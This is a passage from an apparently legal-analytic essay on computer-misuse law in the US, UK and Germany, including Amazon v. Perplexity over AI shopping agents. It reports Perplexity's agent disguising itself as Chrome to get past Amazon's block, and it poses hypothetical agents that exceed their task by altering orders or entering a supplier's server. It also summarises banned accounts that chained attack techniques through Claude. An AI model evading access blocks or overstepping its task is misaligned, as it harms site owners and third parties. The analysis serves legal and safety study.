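In 2022, the Ninth Circuit reconsidered a dispute in which LinkedIn had sent the data company hiQ Labs a cease-and-desist letter telling it to stop copying users' public profiles. The court concluded that hiQ had probably not acted "without authorization", because a website open to everyone has no barrier to access. The ruling was preliminary and concerned pages that anyone could read without an account.

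The Third Circuit addressed workplace policies in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*. The opinion is an appendix to NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), in which the company asked the Supreme Court to put the ruling on hold.

Nicole Durenleau, a manager at the debt-collection company NRA Group, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when she needed a password for an urgent licence renewal. She couldn't reach her work computer, so she gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who signed in as Durenleau at the office and found the password in a spreadsheet called "My Passwords". The next day Badaczewski signed in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account, apparently by accident. Company policy forbade employees to share passwords or store them in readable form. NRA Group sued both women under the CFAA. Both had already complained of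 sexual harassment at the company.

NRA Group argued that Durenleau had done more than breach policy, because its firewalls kept her out of the system while she was at home and she had used her colleague to get round them. The court disagreed. Both women were employees with access to the company's systems, so the gates were up, and the company's policies did not lower them. The court held that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking workplace computer-use policies. It pointed employers to other claims, such as breach of contract and fraud.

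The case goes further than Van Buren because Badaczewski used someone else's login, whereas the sergeant had used his own. NRA Group cited two appeals court opinions from 2012 which had suggested that an employee who obtains information through a colleague's login does so in an unauthorized manner. The Third Circuit also answered that even if Badaczewski lacked authorization, she had not exceeded it intentionally, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. The court says little about whether Durenleau could give her colleague permission, which is a dispute about who may grant access.

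The Third Circuit's *Sur Petition for Rehearing* (2025) replaced the original August opinion with an amended one in October, without changing the result. Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026. Declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the decision, so the question in footnote 8 remains open nationally. The Third Circuit's holding doesn't cover former employees or strangers who ignore a letter.

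### Authorized but improper

For the offence in section 1030(a)(2), these decisions support a version of the strong claim that authorization alone separates administration from intrusion. Van Buren's motive was corrupt, and his search could have endangered the woman if she had been real and not invented by the FBI, but neither fact made him an intruder under the Act. Purpose matters only after a violation has occurred, when it can affect the sentence. According to Assad, the maximum prison term is one year for a simple violation and five years for one committed for private financial gain.

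The claim holds only because the Court gave authorization a narrower meaning than it has in everyday speech. Van Buren's department had restricted the purposes for which he could search, so in the everyday sense his search was unauthorized. A person can misuse a computer in ways that break an employer's rules, justify dismissal and perhaps amount to some other crime, without violating the CFAA.

The same distinction matters for an AI model that searches records or runs commands on request. If an AI company tries to block misuse by having the model judge why a user wants something done, it cannot defend that approach by saying that the CFAA separates insiders from intruders in the same way, because the Supreme Court rejected purpose as the test. The company may still have good reasons to consider intent, since Barrett was interpreting a criminal statute and a model's refusal carries no criminal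 penalty.

Checking facts about the user would not have stopped Van Buren, though. He was a police officer with a valid login and permission to search that database, so a model that verified all three would have run the plate. To refuse, it would have needed information about the $5,000 Albo offered him for the search.

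## Who can give and withdraw authorization

Priya may use the file server because the head of IT gave her permission, which her friend in sales could not have given. Real disputes are often harder to settle because several people have some claim to decide. For example, a company may own a server that holds an employee's account and a customer's private data, while someone else owns the building. If they disagree, a court has to choose whose decision counts.

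### A borrowed password

David Nosal worked for Korn/Ferry, an executive-search firm, and left in 2004 to start a competing business. The firm cancelled his login, and later those of two colleagues who joined him. His former assistant stayed at Korn/Ferry and let the two colleagues use her password. In 2005 they signed in as her and copied information from the firm's database of executives.

A jury convicted Nosal under the CFAA as an accomplice, although he had not signed in himself. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions 2–1. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote for the majority that "without authorization" has its ordinary meaning of "without permission". Korn/Ferry controlled its computers and had expressly withdrawn permission, which the assistant had no power to restore.

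Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, thought that permission from either the system's owner or a legitimate account holder should be enough. He feared that otherwise people who share passwords in ordinary life could be committing a federal crime. For example, a man who asks his wife to sign in to his bank account and pay a bill may well be breaking the bank's rules. McKeown replied that under Reinhardt's rule any employee could let competitors or thieves into a company's systems.

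Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* takes a middle position, arguing that someone who borrows a password is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent, which in law means a person who does a task on another's behalf. The wife who pays her husband's bill passes this test. Nosal's colleagues fail it because they were working for Nosal, not for the assistant whose password they used. Badaczewski probably passes, at least for the first time she signed in as Durenleau, to fetch the password Durenleau needed.

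### When users agree and the platform objects

The Ninth Circuit decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* a week after Nosal's case. Power ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought 100 friends to the site. Users who clicked to take part let Power send promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

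The court said that before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. After the letter arrived, Power needed permission "both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook, which stored their data on its servers. The law firm Jones Day's commentary *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) interprets the case to mean that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users agree to it.

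The court explained its reasoning with the example of a safe-deposit box. A customer lends a friend the key so that the friend can borrow some jewellery, but the friend arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. The customer's permission to open the box doesn't entitle him to return, because the bank controls who enters the building.

The shotgun makes the bank's decision look obviously reasonable, but the court's rule doesn't require a reason. Facebook could have banned Power simply to hold back a competitor. The court did limit the rule by saying that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough to violate the CFAA. Getting round an IP address block is not enough by itself either, since a blocked visitor may not realise the owner has shut them out.

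### Pages open to everyone

An owner has less power over pages that anyone can read, such as the public LinkedIn profiles that hiQ copied. hiQ used the profiles to sell employers information about their own staff, including which employees competitors might try to recruit. After LinkedIn told hiQ to stop copying them in 2017, hiQ sued for the right to continue.

In its 2022 opinion, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that nobody needs permission to read a public page, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw. It distinguished Power Ventures because Facebook had kept its users' data behind a password.

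LinkedIn eventually won. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. LinkedIn's objection had probably not made hiQ an intruder under the CFAA, but the company could enforce a contract that hiQ had accepted.

### The courthouse in Iowa

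In Nosal, Power and hiQ, everyone knew who owned the computers. But a client can be mistaken about what it is entitled to permit, as two security testers discovered in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired their employer, Coalfire, to test the security of court records and buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police.

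The two men showed the deputies a letter from the court administration, and the deputies seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived and arrested the men. The building belonged to the county, and he thought the state had no authority to let anyone break into it. The men spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges.

Coalfire and its client also disagreed about what the contract covered. The documents allowed physical attacks, including lock-picking, but the court administration said afterwards that it had not intended or expected a forced entry. The prosecutor reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued, and in January 2026 Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000, days before trial. Neither case produced a verdict on whether the state could authorize entry to a county building.

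A clearer contract could have settled whether the testers were allowed to enter at night and pick locks, but not the sheriff's objection, because a client can't gain authority over someone else's building by describing the work more precisely. To meet that objection, the testers needed the county's signature, or proof that the court administration could act for the county. Similarly, a company that keeps data on a rented server may be free to permit tests of its own software but not of the machine it runs on.

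The deputies could have confirmed that the letter was genuine and still not known what authority its signer had. The same would have been true of an AI model that received the letter with a request to help plan the entry.

### Amazon's objection to a shopping agent

Power's users gave their permission to a company. People now also give it to AI agents, which can sign in, read pages and buy things for them. The main American case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step.

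Ropes & Gray report that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Browsers send websites a short label identifying themselves, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have revealed the Assistant. The technology blog Educated Guesswork quotes Amazon's complaint that the Assistant's activity appeared to come from Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time, but Perplexity got around the block.

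In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) also argued that Perplexity was harming shoppers because Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. Amazon sued Perplexity four days later under the CFAA and the equivalent California law. It said in its complaint that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025).

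Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stop shoppers from avoiding the advertising in its store. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon earns money from what it shows shoppers, and an agent that goes straight to a product may see little of that material.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She relied on Power Ventures, and her conclusion followed naturally from that precedent because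 Amazon, like Facebook, had refused permission in a letter, and the users' agreement could not override that refusal.

The Ninth Circuit soon paused the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), and heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Stockopedia, an investors' website, carried a news report of both judges' remarks.

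### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August 2026 the three judges lifted the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), sets out the reasoning step by step.

The judges first found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. Only the user's browser, running on the user's machine, requested pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant.

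The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. According to the newsletter HaystackID, Amazon had argued that the Assistant proceeds on its own like an efficient human shopper, with Perplexity's servers directing it. The court disagreed, holding that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant" and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

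The Assistant also could not be the one that accessed the computer. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

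The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were an intruder, its users might be guilty of helping it. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Power Ventures remains good law, but the Ninth Circuit found that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused mostly on authorization. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit also compared Comet with BrandTotal's browser extension, which a California trial court had considered in 2022.

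| Product | What contacted the platform's servers | Did the product's maker access them? |
|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser. The extension collected data already sent to the user's computer | No |
| Perplexity's Comet | The user's browser, with the Assistant following instructions from Perplexity | Probably not |
| Power's promotion | Power's own systems | The court assumed so |
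| An agent running on its maker's computers | The maker's computers | Left open in the Amazon case |

The judges did not decide whether users can authorize an agent over a website's objection. ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that the judges did not address whether Perplexity acted without authorization, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires for such a claim. They expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. They also wrote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

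Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the panel had disregarded the trial judge's findings and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact on which the whole ruling depends.

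Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that Amazon relied on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes.

### Whether an agent inherits its user's permission

The August ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the same agent on its own computers to buy the same kettle for the same customer, Perplexity might become the one accessing Amazon. Many agents already work this way, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses a virtual computer that OpenAI provides.

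Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that if an AI agent was doing what its user asked, courts should presume that the agent's provider shares the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. A website could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for a separate business while signed in as the user.

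Wu argues mainly from agency law and Kerr's rule about borrowed passwords. An account holder can have someone else do a task, and the helper's rights extend only as far as that task. Wu also draws on Van Buren to argue that a customer with a valid login may enter her Amazon account, so an objection to her software concerns how she enters, not whether she may. Finally, Wu argues that a criminal law should give fair warning, and users usually can't tell which machine their agent runs on.

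Amazon argues that a website's owner should decide which agents can access it. Its petition for a rehearing said website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of powerful agents. Amazon has to protect the accounts of customers who never use an agent, and it can't assess an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

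Perplexity's concealment strengthens Amazon's case. If Perplexity believed its users' permission was sufficient, it could have labelled the Assistant openly and defended that position in court. Wu replies that the disguise only kept the Assistant working for users whose logins remained valid. Wu also notes that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites. A right to veto agents would let those retailers block Buy for Me too, though this inconsistency doesn't make Amazon's argument wrong.

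Wu is right that a crime should not depend on whether the same software runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Wu's claim that Amazon objected only to how the customer entered is weaker, because the bank in the Power Ventures analogy also left the customer's access to her safe deposit box untouched and objected only to the person she had sent. Wu acknowledges that Van Buren left open whether such limits count as gates.

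The proposal also works less well when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a kettle, and it opens her past orders and changes her delivery address. The agent seems to have exceeded the permission she gave, but Wu's exception wouldn't apply because it did nothing for its provider's benefit. Courts would need to limit the presumption to the requested task, as well as ask whether the provider had pursued its own ends.

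Lampson's copy flag marks a permission that a user may pass on. Wu in effect presumes that every customer account carries this flag for tasks done on the customer's behalf, while Amazon claims the right to remove it. Computer owners have a stronger claim to remove it from staff accounts. Priya holds adm-04 to do her employer's work, so if the company forbids her to connect an outside AI agent to the file server, her permission to use the server doesn't obviously extend to the agent.

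### Who answers for a tool

The court treated the Assistant as a tool, which cannot commit an offence under the CFAA. Nosal's colleagues were people, so each could commit the offence and Nosal could be their accomplice. When someone uses a software agent, a court has to attribute the access to a person or company, then decide whether that person or company had permission and acted intentionally.

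The person responsible for an agent's access will often be the user. Someone who tells an agent to enter a competitor's server is in much the same position as someone who types the commands. A customer who uses Comet on her own Amazon account faces less legal risk, since breaking a website's terms is not by itself a CFAA violation in the Ninth Circuit. But the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not the one accessing the site. Amazon could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. If it wrote to her personally to tell her to stop, it might also try to use the reasoning of Power Ventures against her.

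A provider is more likely to be sued the more it does itself. Wilson Sonsini advise companies to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the websites their agents visit. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers do to help, and thinks a provider could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. He cites Ticketmaster's 2007 win against a company called RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with buying software and passed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Perplexity still faces possible claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs), which the August ruling didn't address.

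The hardest case is an agent that does something nobody asked for. Section 1030(a)(2) requires intentional access, and once the court has called the agent a tool, that intent has to belong to a person, so Hinderaker's question about whether an agent has intent matters less. Wu cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that since AI programs lack intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. Negligence law does roughly this by requiring reasonable care, but the CFAA offence does not.

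Suppose Priya tells an agent to check the backups on her company's file server, and it follows a network connection into a supplier's server and copies files there. The supplier gave nobody permission, so the entry was unauthorized. Neither Priya nor the agent's provider intended it. The supplier may have a claim against one of them for carelessness, but perhaps nobody has committed the crime of unauthorized access.

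## Where the law also looks at tools, damage and intent

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA, the offence in Van Buren's case, fits the claim that authorization alone separates administration from intrusion. Other offences, in the CFAA and in other countries' laws, also depend on damage, intent or the tools a person makes. A person can commit a computer crime by selling a stolen password without ever accessing the computer it opens, and an administrator can commit one by damaging her employer's server without breaking in.

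### Damage, passwords and extortion

Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA contains three offences of damaging a computer. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so it includes deleting files and taking a website offline. Two of the offences require unauthorized access. One covers intruders who cause damage recklessly, and the other covers those who cause both damage and loss, even by accident. Priya commits neither if she wipes the wrong drive during a repair, because she had permission to access the server.

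The remaining offence applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and "intentionally causes damage without authorization". The authorization must be for the damage, not just for using the computer. In 2011 Michael Thomas, who managed IT operations at a Texas software company called ClickMotive, spent a weekend deleting backups and switching off alerts that would have warned his colleagues of problems, then resigned. Thomas argued that he had full access to the systems and that deleting files was part of his job. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2017 because the company had never permitted him to do that damage.

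Priya deletes old backups too, but with her employer's agreement. Authorization therefore still separates her work from Thomas's, although a prosecutor must also prove damage and intent. The same offence covers people who flood a public website with requests until it stops working. They are allowed to visit the site but not to take it down.

Password trafficking, in section 1030(a)(6), depends less on authorization. Suppose the intruder at Priya's company had bought her password from someone who never logged in with it. There would be no access by the seller to judge as authorized or unauthorized. A prosecutor would have to show that the password could let someone in without authorization and that the seller acted "with intent to defraud". A researcher who finds a list of stolen passwords and sends it to the company also passes on passwords, but without that intent.

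The extortion offence, section 1030(a)(7), does not always require a lack of authorization. If Priya threatened to wipe the file server unless the company paid her $50,000, she could be guilty even though she was authorized to sign in and never carried out the threat. The crime consists of the threat and the intent to extort. Authorization matters only in some versions of the offence, such as threatening to publish data obtained through unauthorized access.

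### Unauthorized access in Britain

Britain's main law against computer intrusion is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, people commit an offence if they cause a computer "to perform any function", intending to get access to a program or data, when they know that the access is unauthorized. They don't have to succeed. An intruder who enters a wrong password has still caused the computer to perform a function, because it checks the password. Because the offence requires knowledge, it doesn't cover a tester who mistypes an address and breaks into a supplier's server, at least until he notices the mistake.

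Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and doesn't have consent from anyone who is. This definition leaves open how narrowly to describe the kind of access, which was also the difficulty with the call-centre worker who looked up her neighbour.

English courts first interpreted authorization broadly. In *DPP v Bignell*, two police officers had asked computer operators to look up some cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The High Court held in 1997 that they had not committed the offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because they were entitled to get information from that computer. The judges thought the Act was meant to protect computer systems from break-ins, not to protect the information in them from misuse. Justice Barrett, writing for the US Supreme Court, reached a similar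 result in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a narrower view in 1999 in a case usually called *ex parte Allison*. Joan Ojomo, a credit analyst at American Express in Florida, had permission to open the customer accounts assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to accomplices, who used them to forge cards and withdraw money. The United States wanted Britain to extradite one accomplice, Allison. A lower court had reasoned that Ojomo was entitled to see that kind of data, but the Lords held that her permission to open some accounts did not extend to similar ones.

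Lord Hobhouse, who gave the leading speech in the Lords, thought the result in Bignell was probably right, but for a different reason. The officers had only made a request, and the operators had permission to answer requests that officers made in the proper form. This reasoning doesn't protect an officer who runs the search personally. British prosecutors have since often used section 1 against officers who looked people up for private reasons, so Van Buren might well have been guilty under British law. Both countries make authorization the test, but their laws differ on whether the reason for a search can limit that authorization.

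British law also considers damage, mainly to decide how serious an offence is. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts by people who intend to impair a computer or are reckless about doing so. Section 3ZA covers unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage of certain kinds, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment when the damage is to human welfare or national security.

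The main case on section 3 and consent concerned David Lennon, a teenager who sent his former employer about five million emails. His lawyers argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court disagreed in 2006, reasoning that the company would plainly have refused if Lennon had asked first. Grimmelmann uses the same hypothetical question to work out what an owner has consented to.

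### Making and supplying tools

Many countries base their computer crime laws on the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. The United States, Britain and Germany have joined. Article 2 requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". According to the treaty's official commentary, a right may come from the owner's consent, a contract, a law or a court order. Police who search a suspect's laptop under a warrant therefore have a right to do so, even if the suspect objects.

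Article 2 also lets countries add conditions, such as requiring that the person got past a security measure. Germany has this condition in § 202a of its criminal code, which covers only data specially protected against unauthorized access. Someone who opens an unprotected folder without permission doesn't commit that offence. German law gives some weight to how a person got in, as does Kerr's proposed test for the CFAA.

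Article 6 of the treaty covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime, and it requires intent that somebody use the program for that purpose. It expressly excludes work such as "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove that a program had no other use. A rule covering every program that could help a criminal would have included ordinary administrative software.

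Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act (listed under *Computer misuse offences* on the government's legislation website) applies to anyone who makes or supplies an article "intending it to be used" for one of the Act's main offences, whatever the article was designed to do. It also applies to anyone who supplies an article believing that such use is likely. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, according to UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, which reproduces an older version of the section. Under that version, people who obtained a tool were guilty only if they meant it to be supplied to someone. Parliament later extended the offence to people who obtain a tool for their own use in such an offence.

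Whether supplying PsExec, the Microsoft program that Priya uses to run commands on other machines, is an offence depends largely on the supplier's state of mind. Microsoft commits no offence by offering it to administrators, although it must know that some intruders download it. A man who emails the same file to a friend, knowing that the friend plans to break into a hospital's network, could be guilty under section 3A. PsExec probably wouldn't fall under Article 6 in either case, because its author wrote it as an administrative tool.

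Suppliers rarely state their intentions, so courts and prosecutors have to infer them. The Crown Prosecution Service advises British prosecutors to consider whether an article is on sale through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. In 2018 a court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years after he admitted offences that included supplying tools to hackers. He had run a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malicious software. Legitimate services also run files through many antivirus programs, but they share the results with antivirus companies. Esteves's site withheld the results from those companies, which suggests it was meant for people who wanted their malware to go undetected.

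Germany's equivalent, § 202c, caused more alarm among security professionals. Since 2007 the law has made it a crime to prepare an unauthorized entry or interception by making, obtaining or distributing passwords or programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. Security testers own many programs that can be used this way. A security entrepreneur, a university teacher and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law put them at risk of prosecution.

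The court dismissed the complaints in 2009, saying the complainants faced no real danger. A program falls under § 202c only if someone developed or modified it with a criminal aim, and that aim shows in the program itself or in the way its maker sells it. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. A tester who uses real malware with a client's consent is also safe, since the test isn't a crime and so the tester isn't preparing one.

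These decisions bring authorization back into the tool offences indirectly, because unauthorized access is part of the definition of the crime that the tool is supposed to assist. But the tool's maker usually has no dealings with the owner of the computer where it ends up, and often doesn't know who that owner is. Courts therefore look at what the maker intended or expected other people to do.

### When prosecutors overlook missing permission

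Security researchers often look for flaws in systems without the owner's invitation, as the stranger who repaired the charity's website did. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must enter a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

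The stranger probably meets these conditions, though changing a live website is riskier than reporting the flaw. He still has no authorization. The policy only guides federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop state prosecutors from charging him or the charity from suing. It also doesn't help everyone with a good reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes that the CFAA ostensibly prohibits "hacking back", in which a victim breaks into the attacker's computer, and that members of Congress have introduced bills to change this.

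The same policy covers the issue that Barrett left open in footnote 8. Under it, prosecutors should charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if the owner has closed off part of the computer through code or configuration, not merely through a contract or staff policy. That would protect Priya from federal prosecution for opening the directors' unlocked folder. A later Justice Department could withdraw the protection without any change in the law.

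German researchers have less protection. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a software company's database with a password he had found in readable form in the company's program. He had reported the flaw. A government draft later that year would have exempted research of this kind, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) again recommended changing the law in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's main computer-science society. The society's announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, also called for better treatment of volunteers who look for flaws.

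British researchers don't yet have a special defence either. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, this is inconsistent because a recent bill gave public-interest defences to people accused of other new offences. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence in December 2025, but in an answer of 23 February 2026 he said the government's review of the Act was ongoing (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity*, 2026). In May the government announced a National Security Bill that would amend the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that this part of the bill would give law enforcement updated powers, and did not mention researchers.

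*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record, cites people who had heard the government's plans and described a very narrow defence. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking whether it was real, although owners usually want proof before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people have this accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the field.

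The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse. Accreditation would make it easier to check who deserves the defence, but it would be little help in judging whether a particular scan was careful. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The proposal would also require researchers to do the work personally, but it's unclear whether that includes work they give to an AI agent. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* welcomed the government's commitment to use the forthcoming bill to reform the law. For now, a British researcher without permission still has to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case isn't in the public interest.

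### How far the law supports the two claims

The law strongly supports the weaker claim that technique alone doesn't determine whether an act is an intrusion. None of the main access offences depends on a particular command or program. Technique isn't sufficient even in Germany, where the offence requires breaking through a security barrier, because a tester who does so with permission commits no crime.

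| Offence | Where authorization comes in | What else a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | The person's access | Intentional access |
| CFAA, intentional damage | The damage, not the access | Damage, and intent to cause it |
| CFAA, password trafficking | What a buyer could do with the password | Intent to defraud |
| CFAA, threatening damage for money | Nowhere | A threat, and intent to extort |
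| UK section 1 | The person's access | Knowledge that the access is unauthorized |
| UK section 3A | The crime the tool would assist | The maker's intent or the supplier's belief |
| German § 202c | The crime the program is for | A criminal purpose, and preparation |

The strong claim holds for the access offences, the ones closest to intrusion. Intent and knowledge affect whether someone is guilty, but they don't turn permitted access into an intrusion. Under the good-faith policy, purpose and harm likewise determine only whether prosecutors should act, not what counts as intrusion. Extortion and toolmaking don't seem to be counterexamples either, because they are different crimes from intrusion. But excluding them makes the claim less useful, because much of what people want computer-misuse law to prevent, including Thomas's sabotage and the sale of Priya's password, doesn't require the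 offender to enter a system without permission.

### AI providers as toolmakers

An AI provider whose model explains how to run a command on another machine is in a similar position to the supplier of PsExec, because it supplies a capability and somebody else decides where to use it. When the model only gives advice, the provider doesn't enter the file server, so whether it had permission to enter is irrelevant. The tool offences are a closer comparison, because they concern what a supplier intends or expects its customers to do.

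It is harder to judge what a supplier expects when it has millions of customers. Suppose a provider's model writes the same administrative script a million times a year, and one request in 10,000 comes from an intruder. The provider can be almost certain that it will help about 100 intruders, even though any particular script is very unlikely to go to one. Section 3A seems to concern the likelihood for each script rather than the total, since it refers to a belief about the article supplied. If the total were the test, Microsoft could hardly distribute PsExec. But a lawmaker deciding what precautions to require might reasonably care more about the total number of intruders helped.

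Some American proposals take that wider view. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten state bills that would regulate AI developers. A Michigan bill, for example, would have large developers plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. None of the ten includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The duties would fall on developers, not researchers, but a developer worried about liability might refuse researchers' requests.

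The comparison with toolmakers is limited because an AI model receives a request before it writes anything, and may receive an explanation too, whereas Microsoft doesn't learn what each administrator plans to do with PsExec. If a user writes that the server belongs to a former employer who has told her to stay out, the provider's system has information that a toolmaker would rarely get. Section 3A doesn't specify whether information that only a model has processed can count as the company's own belief.

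## What an AI model can infer from a request

An intruder can send an AI model the same request as Priya, with the same explanation. One argument leads from this problem to the conclusion that AI companies must check facts about their users:

1. Defenders and intruders use the same techniques.
2. What separates their acts is authorization.
3. The text of a request doesn't reveal whether the person is authorized.
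4. A safeguard should track whatever separates acceptable acts from intrusions.
5. A safeguard therefore needs verified context, meaning facts about the user, the organisation or the target that the provider has checked and not merely been told.

The fifth statement would follow from the first four if they were true without exception. Each of the four has exceptions, which limit how widely the conclusion applies.

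### Techniques and authorization

Data on real attackers mostly support the first statement. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It lists the attack techniques each account holder used and scores each holder's risk from 0 to 100. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk account holders and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that linked the techniques into a complete attack.

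Some techniques were associated with higher risk scores. The 54 account holders who used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the score partly measures how much Claude contributed to the harm, so hands-on work inside a network would tend to rate higher anyway. The sample also contains no legitimate users like Priya, so it can't show how often they ask for the same help.

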